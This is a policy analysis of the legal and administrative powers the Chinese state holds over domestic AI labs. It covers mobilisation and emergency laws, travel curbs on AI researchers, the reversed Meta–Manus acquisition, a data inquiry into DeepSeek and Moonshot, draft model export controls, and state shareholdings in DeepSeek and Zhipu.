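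One part of the plan could still help a government that later wanted to pool chips. It calls for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, common standards for connecting data centres, and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium says the purpose is to reduce waste by sending work to half-idle data centres. But officials who can already see where the country's chips are and send work to them would need less time to commandeer them. The very large clusters are the most important part to monitor, because training one large model across many sites is much harder than scheduling ordinary jobs across them.

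Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe advisers' doubts that larger training runs of the same kind will lead to AGI. In a crisis, leaders who hear this advice have less reason to merge the labs to pool their chips. But the advice dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Powers that do not need a war

Party plans set goals that officials must pursue, and emergency laws give them legal powers. Six sets of rules could apply to an AI lab, and most can be used in peacetime.

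| Rules | When they apply | What officials could require of a lab | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Law (2015) | At all times, with extra powers in an emergency, war or mobilisation | Help for security agencies and the army | Other laws supply most of the detail |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | At all times | Support for intelligence work, and silence about it | No power to run the company |
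| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | When officials classify information | Secrecy, and restrictions on staff travel and job changes | Covers classified work only |
| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | Disasters, accidents, epidemics and public security incidents | Equipment and premises, or a halt to dangerous activity | Return of property and compensation |
| Supply chain rules (March 2026) | A disruption that threatens national or economic security | Cooperation when the state intervenes in production and distribution | State Council approval |
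| Defence Mobilisation Law (revised 2026) | A mobilisation decision, or a direct threat that cannot wait for one | Chips, premises, staff, and priority supply of technology, data and software | Ends when the threat ends, with compensation |

The intelligence and secrecy laws are the natural route to state custody of a model. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn of it secret. If the Ministry of State Security wanted early access to a model that could find software flaws, it could cite this article, and the lab would have trouble finding a legal ground to refuse. Lawyers disagree about how far the words "in accordance with the law" narrow the duty. The State Secrets Law would then keep the arrangement secret. Companies must pass a secrecy review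 before taking on classified work, and employees in classified posts need permission to travel abroad and face limits on their next job. A lab could not publish the weights of a model that officials had classified.

The Emergency Response Law is the obvious law to use in an AI accident. If a model enabled a cyberattack that shut down part of the power grid, governments could prohibit the use of dangerous equipment, close premises and suspend business activity that might make the damage worse. They could also requisition equipment and sites for the response, but would have to return them and pay compensation. These powers would be enough to switch a model off, but they would not help a government build a better one.

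A cut-off from foreign chips falls most directly under the State Council's rules on industrial and supply chain security, which took effect on 31 March 2026. *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security*, a guide from the law firm CMS, describes them as China's first dedicated regulation on the subject. If a disruption threatens national or economic security, authorities may intervene in production, logistics and distribution with the State Council's approval, and companies and individuals must cooperate. Officials could use this power to decide which customers a chip factory serves first, without anyone declaring an emergency or mobilising the army.

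Most of the rules' protective measures apply to critical sectors, but Beijing had not published the list of those sectors when CMS wrote. Semiconductors are very likely to be on it, but AI models may not be. It is also unclear whether "distribution" covers chips that a company has already installed in its own data centre. Telling a factory to sell to Huawei before Alibaba is supply-chain management, but telling Alibaba to hand over chips it bought last year looks more like requisition, which other laws cover.

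The rules also require companies and research institutes to keep their core technology, information systems and data secure and under control. An official who disliked open-weight releases might try to use that article to object to them. If Beijing bans dealings with a foreign company and a Chinese firm continues them, the firm can lose government contracts and the right to send data abroad, and the state can stop people from leaving the country. That last power overlaps with the exit rules of 2026.

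### A war over Taiwan

The Defence Mobilisation Law, which applies in war, grants by far the strongest powers. The legislature took up a revised text in April 2026 (Xinhua, *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading*, 2026) and adopted it on 28 August. The revised law, the first update since 2010, took effect on 1 October (China Daily, *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities*, 2026). The draft, which NPC Observer's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, had 80 articles and the adopted law has 82, so some article numbers and details will have changed.

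Under the draft's Articles 12 and 13, the State Council and the Central Military Commission propose mobilisation, the legislature's standing committee decides on it, and Xi as president issues the order. The order can cover all or part of the country. If a direct threat calls for an immediate response, the State Council and the military commission may begin the necessary measures and report to the legislature at the same time. That exception would probably matter a great deal in a conflict over Taiwan, because a government hoping to surprise its opponent would not want a public vote on mobilisation weeks before it attacked. Xi chairs the military commission and leads the party, so none of these steps would delay him for long.

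Article 61 allows governments at county level and above to requisition civilian resources when reserves cannot meet the need in time. These resources include facilities, equipment, sites and other goods that organisations or individuals own or use. A data centre and its chips easily fit this definition. A start-up like Moonshot may rent its computing power from a larger company, but that should not matter, since the article covers things people use as well as things they own. The army would submit a request, the local government would register the equipment and issue a receipt, and the operator would have to accept. If the army needed the data centre altered, for example to cut it off from the public internet, local governments and military bodies would organise the work, and the operator could not lawfully obstruct it.

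The state can also control a computing cluster through its electricity supply. Article 71 allows special controls over energy supply, telecommunications and information networks in the mobilised area. Officials could redirect a company's power to another user without seizing its chips. The law would not protect access to chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Foreign governments or cloud companies could cut off that access on the first day of a war, just as the army was claiming part of the domestic supply.

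Model weights are harder to fit into the law. Articles 45 and 47, on military production, refer to "technology, data and software", but the definition of what governments may requisition does not. The requisition rules are also written for objects that one party takes, uses and gives back. Copying a file leaves the original with its owner, so a receipt for the copy would mean little.

Procurement rules would be more useful to the army. Under Article 47, firms with military research or production tasks must fulfil their contracts, and companies that supply them with technology, data or software must put their needs first. Article 77 penalises companies that refuse or deliberately delay military procurement. The army could therefore order a version of a lab's best model for its own servers, and an arms manufacturer that relied on the same model could demand engineers' time ahead of the lab's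 other customers. For open-weight models, the army would need only the engineers' help, since it could already have the weights.

**Engineers.** The draft requires men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service, with exceptions for illness, pregnancy, work in schools and care homes, and a few other cases. The age limits do not apply to people with special technical skills. Those who serve must follow orders and keep secrets, and their employers must keep paying them. Army units would command those directly supporting combat.

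The draft defines defence service as support for military operations, relief of war damage and help with public order. An engineer who keeps a military targeting or translation system running would fit that definition, but a researcher working on next year's model fits it rather badly. Article 47 is the better basis for reassigning research staff. It lets ministries organise companies to lend technology and personnel to firms with military tasks. Together with the power to impose special working arrangements in companies, it would allow the state to send people from DeepSeek or Qwen to work somewhere else.

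If a lab refused to cooperate, the government would order it to comply by a deadline, then force it to comply, and could also fine it. Employees who evaded service would likewise be ordered and then forced to comply, but not fined. More serious cases could lead to prosecution. Officials who failed to carry out mobilisation orders would also face discipline, so local governments would have little freedom to protect a favoured company.

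No article allows the state to merge companies or transfer their shares. It could, however, requisition several labs' clusters, borrow their researchers and give one institution a military research contract, which together would effectively consolidate the labs. Some features of the law would make this harder. Article 62 names only the armed forces, the armed police and the militia as bodies that request civilian resources, so a civilian commission would have to run its programme through the army. Authority is also divided. The State Council and the military commission make the large decisions, a mobilisation committee coordinates under the party leadership, local governments carry out requisitions and the army commands support units. The measures are also temporary, and officials must lift them when the threat has gone, return what they took and compensate the owners for direct losses.

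The law is much better suited to using the AI that exists when a war starts than to training new models, because its powers are temporary and a training programme might last a year or more. Within days, the army could be running the labs' current models in requisitioned data centres, with the labs' engineers on call.

War might not be the only trigger for mobilisation. The adopted law defines mobilisation as a response to threats to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and "development interests". The 2010 law, in the trade agency JETRO's Japanese translation, opens with the same list except for development interests. It already included unity and security, although *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026), by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, presents them as new grounds too. Read literally, "development interests" would cover an embargo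 on chips, which threatens China's development. The rest of the definition makes that use less likely, because it refers to moving quickly between peace and war and turning economic strength into defence capability. The supply chain rules would also be a simpler way to respond to a trade embargo.

### Powers and intent

Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service connects the revised law mainly with a major conflict over Taiwan. That is a reasonable guess about what worries Beijing, though Ukraine is at war with Russia, one of China's closest partners. The law does not show that Beijing has decided on a war, still less that it has plans for the AI labs, since governments also write mobilisation laws for wars they hope to avoid. The United States has had the power to put defence orders ahead of civilian ones since the Defense Production Act of 1950, and American AI labs remain private.

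The law's text gives little sign that its drafters had frontier AI in mind. The April draft refers to data, software and information networks, but never to AI models or computing power. Before the vote, legislators added a provision that, according to China Daily, commits the state to developing "national defense mobilization capabilities in emerging fields". The Five-Year Plan uses "emerging fields" for AI and integrated circuits in its chapter on education, so AI probably counts. Drones, satellites and cyber operations probably count too, and one sentence is not enough to tell which of these the legislators cared about.

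Legal limits also do not reliably show what Beijing would refrain from doing. The reported pressure on DeepSeek, for example, came with no published order. The party's authority over officials, banks and state companies does not come from the mobilisation law. If the leadership wanted a merger that the law did not provide for, it could get the companies' consent, which few founders would withhold in wartime, or have the legislature pass a new decision. The lack of a power to merge companies shows that the law's drafters did not provide for consolidation, but it would not stop a determined leadership.

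Public plans are good evidence of what Beijing wants officials and companies to do, since both have to act on them, but a secret programme would not appear in them. The plan's small clause on AGI is therefore strong evidence against an open national campaign but only weak evidence against a classified one.

Outsiders may learn more from the draft mobilisation law's peacetime duties than from its wartime powers. Under the draft, the state would survey the country's mobilisation potential as part of government statistics, draw up a catalogue of products and construction projects that must meet military requirements, and give selected firms tasks to prepare for. Those firms would have to keep technology, data, software and trained teams in reserve and take part in drills. According to China Daily, officials have said that supporting regulations will follow. Much of this will be secret, but if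 a catalogue listed large AI clusters, or a lab told its shareholders that it had a mobilisation task, that would show that officials in Beijing had begun to plan for the labs in particular. Such a disclosure would most likely come from Zhipu or MiniMax, which are both listed in Hong Kong.

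## Reported controls on AI staff, company sales and technology exports

From early 2025 to late 2026, Chinese officials tightened controls on AI researchers' travel, the sale of AI companies and technology exports. None of this required an emergency law. Most of the measures steer companies without putting them under direct state control, and nearly all restrict what can leave China.

| Date | Measure | Evidence | Level | Apparent reason |
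|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in passports | Anonymous sources | Steering, if officials ordered it | Leaks after DeepSeek's sudden success |
| March 2025 | Warnings against travel to the United States | Anonymous sources | Steering | Leaks, and arrests abroad |
| April 2026 | AI firms told to refuse American capital without clearance | Press report | Steering | Foreign influence |
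| April 2026 | Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | Official statement | Steering | Loss of technology and people |
| May 2026 | Some private-sector AI staff need approval to travel | Anonymous sources | Steering | Loss of technology and people |
| July 2026 | Talks on limiting foreign access to top models | Press report | Custody, if carried out | Mythos |
| September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology export rules | Published regulation | Supervision | Technology leaks |
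| September 2026 | Inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot | Anonymous sources | Supervision | User data sent abroad |
| September 2026 | Some families need approval to travel | Anonymous sources | Steering | Emigration |
| October 2026 | Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies | Official draft | Custody, at the border only | Technology leaks and misuse |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek and MiniMax register models for release abroad | State-linked account | Supervision | New registration rule |

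Only the July talks followed directly from a security shock. The other measures look like responses to a sale, a leak or the ordinary risk that talented people will leave.

### Travel limits on AI staff

The first reports came in March 2025, about two months after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, when The Information wrote that employees who worked on the company's models had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely. It was unclear how many of DeepSeek's 130 or so employees this affected, or whether the order came from managers or the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

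If managers decided on their own to hold employees' passports, this is not an example of state control. They had reason to, since a lab that small can lose much of its know-how when a few people leave for rivals. But holding passports doesn't stop engineers from joining a Chinese rival such as ByteDance. It protects against foreign employers and foreign governments, which worry officials at least as much as managers. Officials in Zhejiang were also vetting the company's investors at about the same time. State pressure of some kind therefore seems more likely than not.

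That month the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was essential. Officials feared that travellers would leak sensitive information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, or that a foreign government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The last fear had a precedent in December 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at America's request. She did not get home until September 2021. The authorities did not ban these trips, so this was a mild form of steering.

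By May 2026 some of this advice had become a requirement. Government agencies had begun to make some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which ThePrint reprinted in full as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips, but they did not necessarily have to wait for permission. The stricter rule covered some founders, researchers and executives. University researchers in key fields, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies had faced such limits for years, but it was unusual for the government to extend them to private firms.

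Officials reportedly chose people for the list by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. Because the list names individuals, it would still cover an engineer who left Alibaba to found a start-up, whereas a rule for Alibaba's staff would not. The list would also help the government staff a joint programme if it later wanted one, but it isn't evidence of such a plan, since officials need the same list to control travel.

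On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The rule was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it covered every listed person's family, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Bloomberg's sources expected the list of people to grow. Two of them said agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

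Extending the limits to families suggests that officials worry about engineers leaving for good. Keeping an engineer's children in Hangzhou does little to stop the engineer from giving away a secret on a business trip, but it makes it harder for the whole family to emigrate and gives the engineer a strong reason to come back. According to 吳, the official aim is to stop relatives from becoming a channel for leaks, but outside observers suspect it is to stop families from fleeing together. Officials wanted these limits without a crisis, and China had already applied similar ones to some relatives of people in sensitive state posts.

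Everything known about the travel limits comes from anonymous people who spoke to three news organisations. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's May report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment.

Other outlets repeated the stories and sometimes altered them. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the DeepSeek passports to 2026 instead of 2025. It also describes Bloomberg's May report as being about researchers surrendering passports to their employers, but the text in ThePrint describes approvals before travel and mentions passports only at state-owned companies. Counting articles therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

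Some leading AI researchers in China quite likely need permission to go abroad. Three newsrooms reported similar travel restrictions over about eighteen months, and Chinese officials have long controlled scientists' travel in other fields. The number of researchers affected could be a few dozen or a few thousand. The Next Web's figure of several thousand is a guess about where the policy is heading.

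It is also unclear from the sources who orders the limits. According to The Next Web, staff are sometimes told that the limits are company policy and sometimes that they are government guidance, because their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. A company that expects an official request may well impose the limit before the request arrives. Researchers would notice no difference, but outsiders would find it harder to measure the extent of state control.

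So far the travel limits have only widened, which fits Naughton's account of a lasting shift towards security better than Zhang's account of swings between harshness and tolerance. But eighteen months is too short to decide between them.

### What the new exit rules allow

Amid these reports, Beijing announced new exit rules on 31 July 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed them as State Council Order 841, and they took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). 吳's view in the Newtalk article that the order is the legal basis for the later tightening is hard to accept given the wording of Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides in Chinese and English.

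Article 4 allows officials to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country on three grounds. The immigration authorities can bar people for six months to three years after administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. Other officials can impose a ban of the same length on people whose unlawful acts abroad endangered national security. The commerce ministry or another central department can also bar citizens who violate "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

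All three grounds require the person to have already broken a rule, so Article 4 does not cover a DeepSeek researcher who has done nothing wrong, however much that researcher knows. The article also does not require anyone to seek approval before a trip, and it does not mention spouses or children. Bloomberg reported the approvals almost four months before the order took effect.

The approvals must therefore have another basis. The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets central departments bar people from leaving if they may endanger national security or interests, even if they have committed no offence. It covers bans rather than permissions, but officials could use the threat of a ban to make researchers ask before travelling. The travel limits in the State Secrets Law apply only to classified posts, which are presumably rare at a lab that publishes its models. The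 most likely basis is an unpublished internal instruction. Officials can issue or withdraw one quickly, and the people on the list have no text to appeal against.

Order 841 may matter more for future cases. In *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, Zhou (2026) points out that bans for technology violations have no fixed time limit, unlike other bans. Officials need only show that harm might occur. Article 6 requires them to give the person written reasons, the legal basis and an explanation of how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. In those cases, a traveller might first learn of the ban at passport control.

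If the export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October take effect, an engineer who sent restricted model technology abroad without a licence would risk being barred indefinitely from leaving China. That penalty is severe, but it is a form of supervision because it punishes people who break published rules. The unpublished approvals go further because they give officials a say over people who have broken no rules.

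### Manus and the sale of AI companies

Beijing's most forceful known action against an AI company targeted Manus, which trains no models. Manus sells an AI agent that carries out tasks such as coding or market research and runs on Western models, according to Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The company began in China, closed its offices there in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, where its parent company also re-incorporated. In December, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that no Chinese owners would remain.

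China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would check whether the deal was legal. In March the Financial Times reported that two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, had met officials from the National Development and Reform Commission in Beijing. The officials reportedly questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them that they could not leave China. The newspaper cited three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says (2)* (2026). The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson told reporters that he was unaware of the reported ban, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). Beijing routinely stops people it may investigate from leaving the country (Fortune, 2026), so officials would not have needed any special power over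 AI companies.

In a one-sentence statement on 27 April, the commission prohibited the foreign acquisition and required the parties to withdraw. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) report in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* that the commission's office for reviewing the security of foreign investment made the decision and gave no reasons. They quote Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who thinks Beijing sees AI talent as a core national security asset and compares the ban to American export controls and investment curbs. The order came less than a month before Donald Trump was due to visit Beijing, so officials were evidently willing to risk a dispute with Washington over one start-up.

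By then Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta, and undoing the purchase took months. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data, while the founders tried to raise $1 billion for a buyback, according to The Next Web (2026). In August former investors bought the company for $2 billion, roughly the price Meta had agreed to pay. Tencent took over the stake that Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, had held before the Meta deal, and became the largest shareholder, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026).

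The outcome is a better example of state steering than of nationalisation. The state decided who could not own Manus, but private investors paid to undo the deal, and none of the named investors is a state body. Beijing also does not seem to have made the company move back to China. Manus said it would keep storing user data in the United States and Singapore, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026).

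The case also shows how hard it is for a Chinese founder to get out of the state's reach. Manus had a Singaporean parent and an American buyer, and most of its employees worked in Singapore. Its remaining ties to China were mainly its founders, some older companies registered in Beijing and technology that the authorities considered Chinese, but these were enough to keep it within the state's reach. If Beijing tried to merge the labs, founders could not count on basing their companies abroad to keep them out.

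Other labs seem to have drawn that conclusion. The Next Web reported in May that Moonshot and several other start-ups were thinking of moving their legal home back to mainland China, partly because officials had signalled that companies incorporated abroad would find it harder to list at home. In late April the planning commission and other agencies had also told Moonshot, ByteDance and the start-up StepFun to refuse American money in new funding rounds unless they got clearance. Beijing can restructure a lab with a mainland parent and Chinese shareholders much more easily than one owned by a foreign holding company. Officials probably want these changes to keep technology in China, but the changes would also remove a practical obstacle to taking labs over later.

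Beijing added rules on outbound investment in July 2026. Such rules govern the money and assets that Chinese people and companies move abroad. Manus moved to Singapore before it was sold. Supervising such moves would let officials stop a company from leaving, which is simpler than forcing a foreign owner to give it back.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026, according to people cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. A 154-page report that Anthropic published on 10 September prompted the investigation. In it, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of passing their customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers, a form of distillation.

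The regulator summoned all seven labs but soon focused on two and questioned staff at both. It had not decided on a penalty by 22 September, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). Neither company had commented, and the account relies on one publication's reporting.

According to one of the reporters who broke the story, the regulator chose Moonshot and DeepSeek because of the examples in Anthropic's report, and its concern was user data. Anthropic said Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. A Chinese official who pasted a confidential document into Moonshot's chatbot could have unknowingly sent it to an American company. If the government had wanted to punish its labs for copying American models, it would have started with Alibaba, to which Anthropic attributed more than 151 million of the roughly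 190 million exchanges it counted. Anthropic attributed about 23 million to Moonshot and a little over 12 million to DeepSeek.

For years the regulator has overseen data leaving the country, so this is supervision. The security concern was real but narrow, and nothing in the reports suggests that officials wanted any control over either lab's research.

Moonshot's traffic ran from May to July, but the inquiry seems to have begun only after an American competitor publicly described the practice. If so, the regulator knew little about how two of China's leading labs handled their customers' requests.

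### Controls on exporting models

Mythos prompted talks, reported by Reuters in July 2026, about limiting foreign access to China's best models. Of all the measures, these talks come closest to a crisis response.

The 16 October proposal was narrower. AsiaOne reported that it exempted online access, including through the programming interfaces that let other companies' software call a model. Officials either dropped the broader idea or left it for a more serious emergency.

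The draft does not look like an emergency measure. It adds 40 technologies to an existing catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Global Times. China leads the world in solar manufacturing and wants to keep that lead, and no security scare prompted the solar entries. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Governments usually say this about export controls, but the mixture of industries makes it more believable here. Officials also justified the AI controls on safety grounds, citing the danger of misuse and the need to keep AI under human control, ChinaTechNews reported.

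Some coverage made the controls sound further along than they were. Chan (2026) was headlined *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, but the list it covered was still open for public comment until 15 November. Only the separate registration rule had taken effect, on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

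The measures give the state different levels of control. A company that registers a transfer only informs the government, which is supervision. A licence requirement goes further because officials can stop a lab from releasing a model abroad, which gives the state a kind of custody over the model. But the draft provides for automatic licences for open-source releases, so a lab that publishes its weights would face little more than paperwork, as long as the licences really are automatic.

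The outright export bans cover defence as well as AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure or core government work. A lab could therefore publish one model freely but be barred from exporting another that it built for a ministry. The state could take custody of the second model without interfering with the first. This arrangement is attractive to a government that wants reliable access to AI without damaging the companies that make it, and it does not lead naturally to a merger of the labs.

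The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations were the first known test of the registration rule. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian announced them on 22 October, six days after the rule took effect. The account had a reason to reassure foreign customers, but it seems unlikely to have invented registrations that either company could contradict. Officials can check forms in six days, but a serious test of whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid would probably take longer.

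Nobody can recall published weights, so any control on open-weight models has to come before release. Registration and licensing would give Beijing advance notice of each model and a chance to object, though no report so far describes an objection. If a lab produced a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, officials could keep it in China by withholding the automatic licence for that one model, without seizing the company or restricting its other releases and research.

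## State money, chip supply and military contracts

State-backed investors own roughly 5 percent of DeepSeek, and less than a tenth of that holding reportedly carries votes. Company registers make such precise figures possible, whereas the reports of travel limits rest on what a few anonymous people told journalists. Lin suggests also looking at how much of a firm's revenue comes from government contracts, whether its senior people hold posts in state institutes or once served in the military, and whether it gives the state technology that officials cannot get elsewhere. Chip supply also matters, because a lab cannot train models without chips. The evidence is best on shareholdings and much thinner on chips. There is plenty of evidence on army contracts, but it is easy to misread.

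### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Until 2026 DeepSeek's only funding came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of founder Liang Wenfeng, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). In June it raised about 51 billion yuan, a little over $7 billion. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan himself and became the largest backer, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Many people had expected a state fund to lead the round. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the central government set up in 2025, contributed about 1 billion yuan, while Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

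The terms were unusual. Two people told The Information that investors would share in DeepSeek's profits but have no votes, could not sell for five years and should not expect board seats. The national AI fund was the one exception. It bought its shares directly from the company, has votes and may sell at any time.

The fund's billion yuan bought only about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, according to the company register as reported in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The other outside investors paid about 30 billion yuan for their shares, which they hold through a partnership that owned 8.52 percent. Both stakes imply that the company is worth about 350 billion yuan, within the range of roughly 330 billion to 400 billion estimated after the June round.

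The second round, in October, was twice as large and brought in far more state money. DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan, according to press reports. The company has not confirmed the amount, but registration records list the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). State investors supplied 27 percent of the October money, up from 2 percent in June, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The state investors include the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and two investment banks, CICC and Citic Securities. The national AI fund added another billion yuan.

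| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51bn yuan | About 105.5bn yuan |
| Valuation afterwards | 330bn to 400bn yuan | About 615.5bn yuan |
| Share of the money from state investors | About 2 percent | About 27 percent |
| Money from the national AI fund | About 1bn yuan | About 1bn yuan |
| AI fund's stake afterwards | 0.28 percent | About 0.4 percent (estimate) |
| Votes for other outside investors | None | None |

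The register supports the 27 percent figure. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists what each of the 31 new investing entities contributed. The entries linked to the five state companies above and to SMIC, the state-backed chipmaker, together with the AI fund's billion, add up to about 27 percent of the round.

New investors received about 17.4 percent of DeepSeek in October, so the state investors among them hold only about 4.7 percent of the company. The AI fund's June stake brings the total to just under 5 percent.

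If the AI fund again invested directly in DeepSeek, it would now own about 0.4 percent of the company. The October investors' partnership owns 17.265 percent, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek's registered capital grew by slightly more than the partnership's share, and the difference equals 0.16 percent of the company, about what a billion yuan would have bought. That difference would be the fund's new stake, added to its June stake, which shrank to about 0.23 percent when DeepSeek issued new shares.

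The 5 percent is a minimum, because state money could also have come in through the investors in private funds. 杨 found that Monolith, a private venture capital firm, put 7.5 billion yuan into the October round through a fund whose investors include 13 listed companies. One of them is Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder is a state-owned company.

### What the fund's votes are worth

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang owns about 67.42 percent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, raise its capital or merge it with another company, and Liang has slightly more than that on his own. He also owns 99 percent of the firm that manages both investor partnerships, according to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026). If that firm votes the partnerships' shares, Liang controls about nine votes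 in ten. The AI fund cannot outvote him or block a decision unless DeepSeek's unpublished articles give it a special right.

The AI fund's small direct stake gives it regular information and a formal way to raise concerns, but no say over what DeepSeek trains. Any direct shareholder in a Chinese limited company can attend its meetings, read its accounts and board minutes, and ask to inspect its books. Tencent has put in 20 billion yuan over the two rounds, as 郭 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, but it has none of these rights over DeepSeek because it invested as a member of a partnership. The AI fund has them, although it invested only a tenth as much. It could also sell its stake to another state body without waiting five years.

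The fund's stake in DeepSeek probably adds little to the pressure that officials could already apply to its founder, Liang. He would listen to a fund backed by the central government however few votes it had, but he had to listen to the government even before the fund bought any shares. Officials in Zhejiang were reportedly vetting DeepSeek's investors in early 2025, when the state owned none of the company.

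DeepSeek also seems to have dictated the terms in October. People close to the deal told 杨 that the company screened prospective backers, including the investors behind the venture funds, and gave them little information. When backers asked for better terms, DeepSeek mostly replied that there was no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through the partnership. A government that wanted to take over DeepSeek by buying shares would hardly have let state companies accept these terms.

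The state investors have ordinary commercial reasons to back DeepSeek. Citic Securities is preparing the company for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services that can run its models. Ministries could tell all of these investors to act together in a crisis, but the investors currently have no voting rights.

DeepSeek's listing should produce better evidence. The company reportedly plans to submit its prospectus by the end of 2026 and to list in 2027, according to 刘. A prospectus has to describe who controls the company, any special voting rights, its main customers and suppliers, and its government subsidies, so any unreported veto held by the AI fund ought to appear there.

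### Zhipu, Moonshot and the normal level of state money

State investment in a Chinese technology company is too common to be much evidence of the government's intentions. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the money committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to data in Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. That figure covers commitments to investment funds, so it is not exactly comparable with one company's funding round, but the 19 percent that state investors contributed to DeepSeek over its two rounds still looks low. DeepSeek could raise so much private money because investors were competing to invest.

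Zhipu has had state shareholders for longer. Local government investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought into it in early 2025, and funds from the city of Beijing have backed it too. 新京报's *解禁日临近，智谱获近七成基石投资者表态长期持有* (2026) reports that one of the large investors that bought shares when Zhipu listed in Hong Kong manages money for Beijing's AI industry fund and three other city funds, and that it promised in July 2026 to keep its shares. 财新网's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026) reports that such investors bought only 5.76 percent of the company in total. Nearly 70 percent of those shares belong to holders who made the same promise, several of them private, so the Beijing funds own less than 4 percent of Zhipu through this investor.

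The local investors also want different things. A city usually buys into a lab to attract offices, jobs and tax revenue, and other cities invest in the same lab for the same reasons. Zhipu and a Hangzhou state investor set up a 1 billion yuan fund in October 2026 to back unlisted companies, according to 东方财富网. This looks like a business partnership in which Zhipu helps the city choose start-ups. To direct Zhipu through its shareholders, Beijing would first have to get several city governments to agree.

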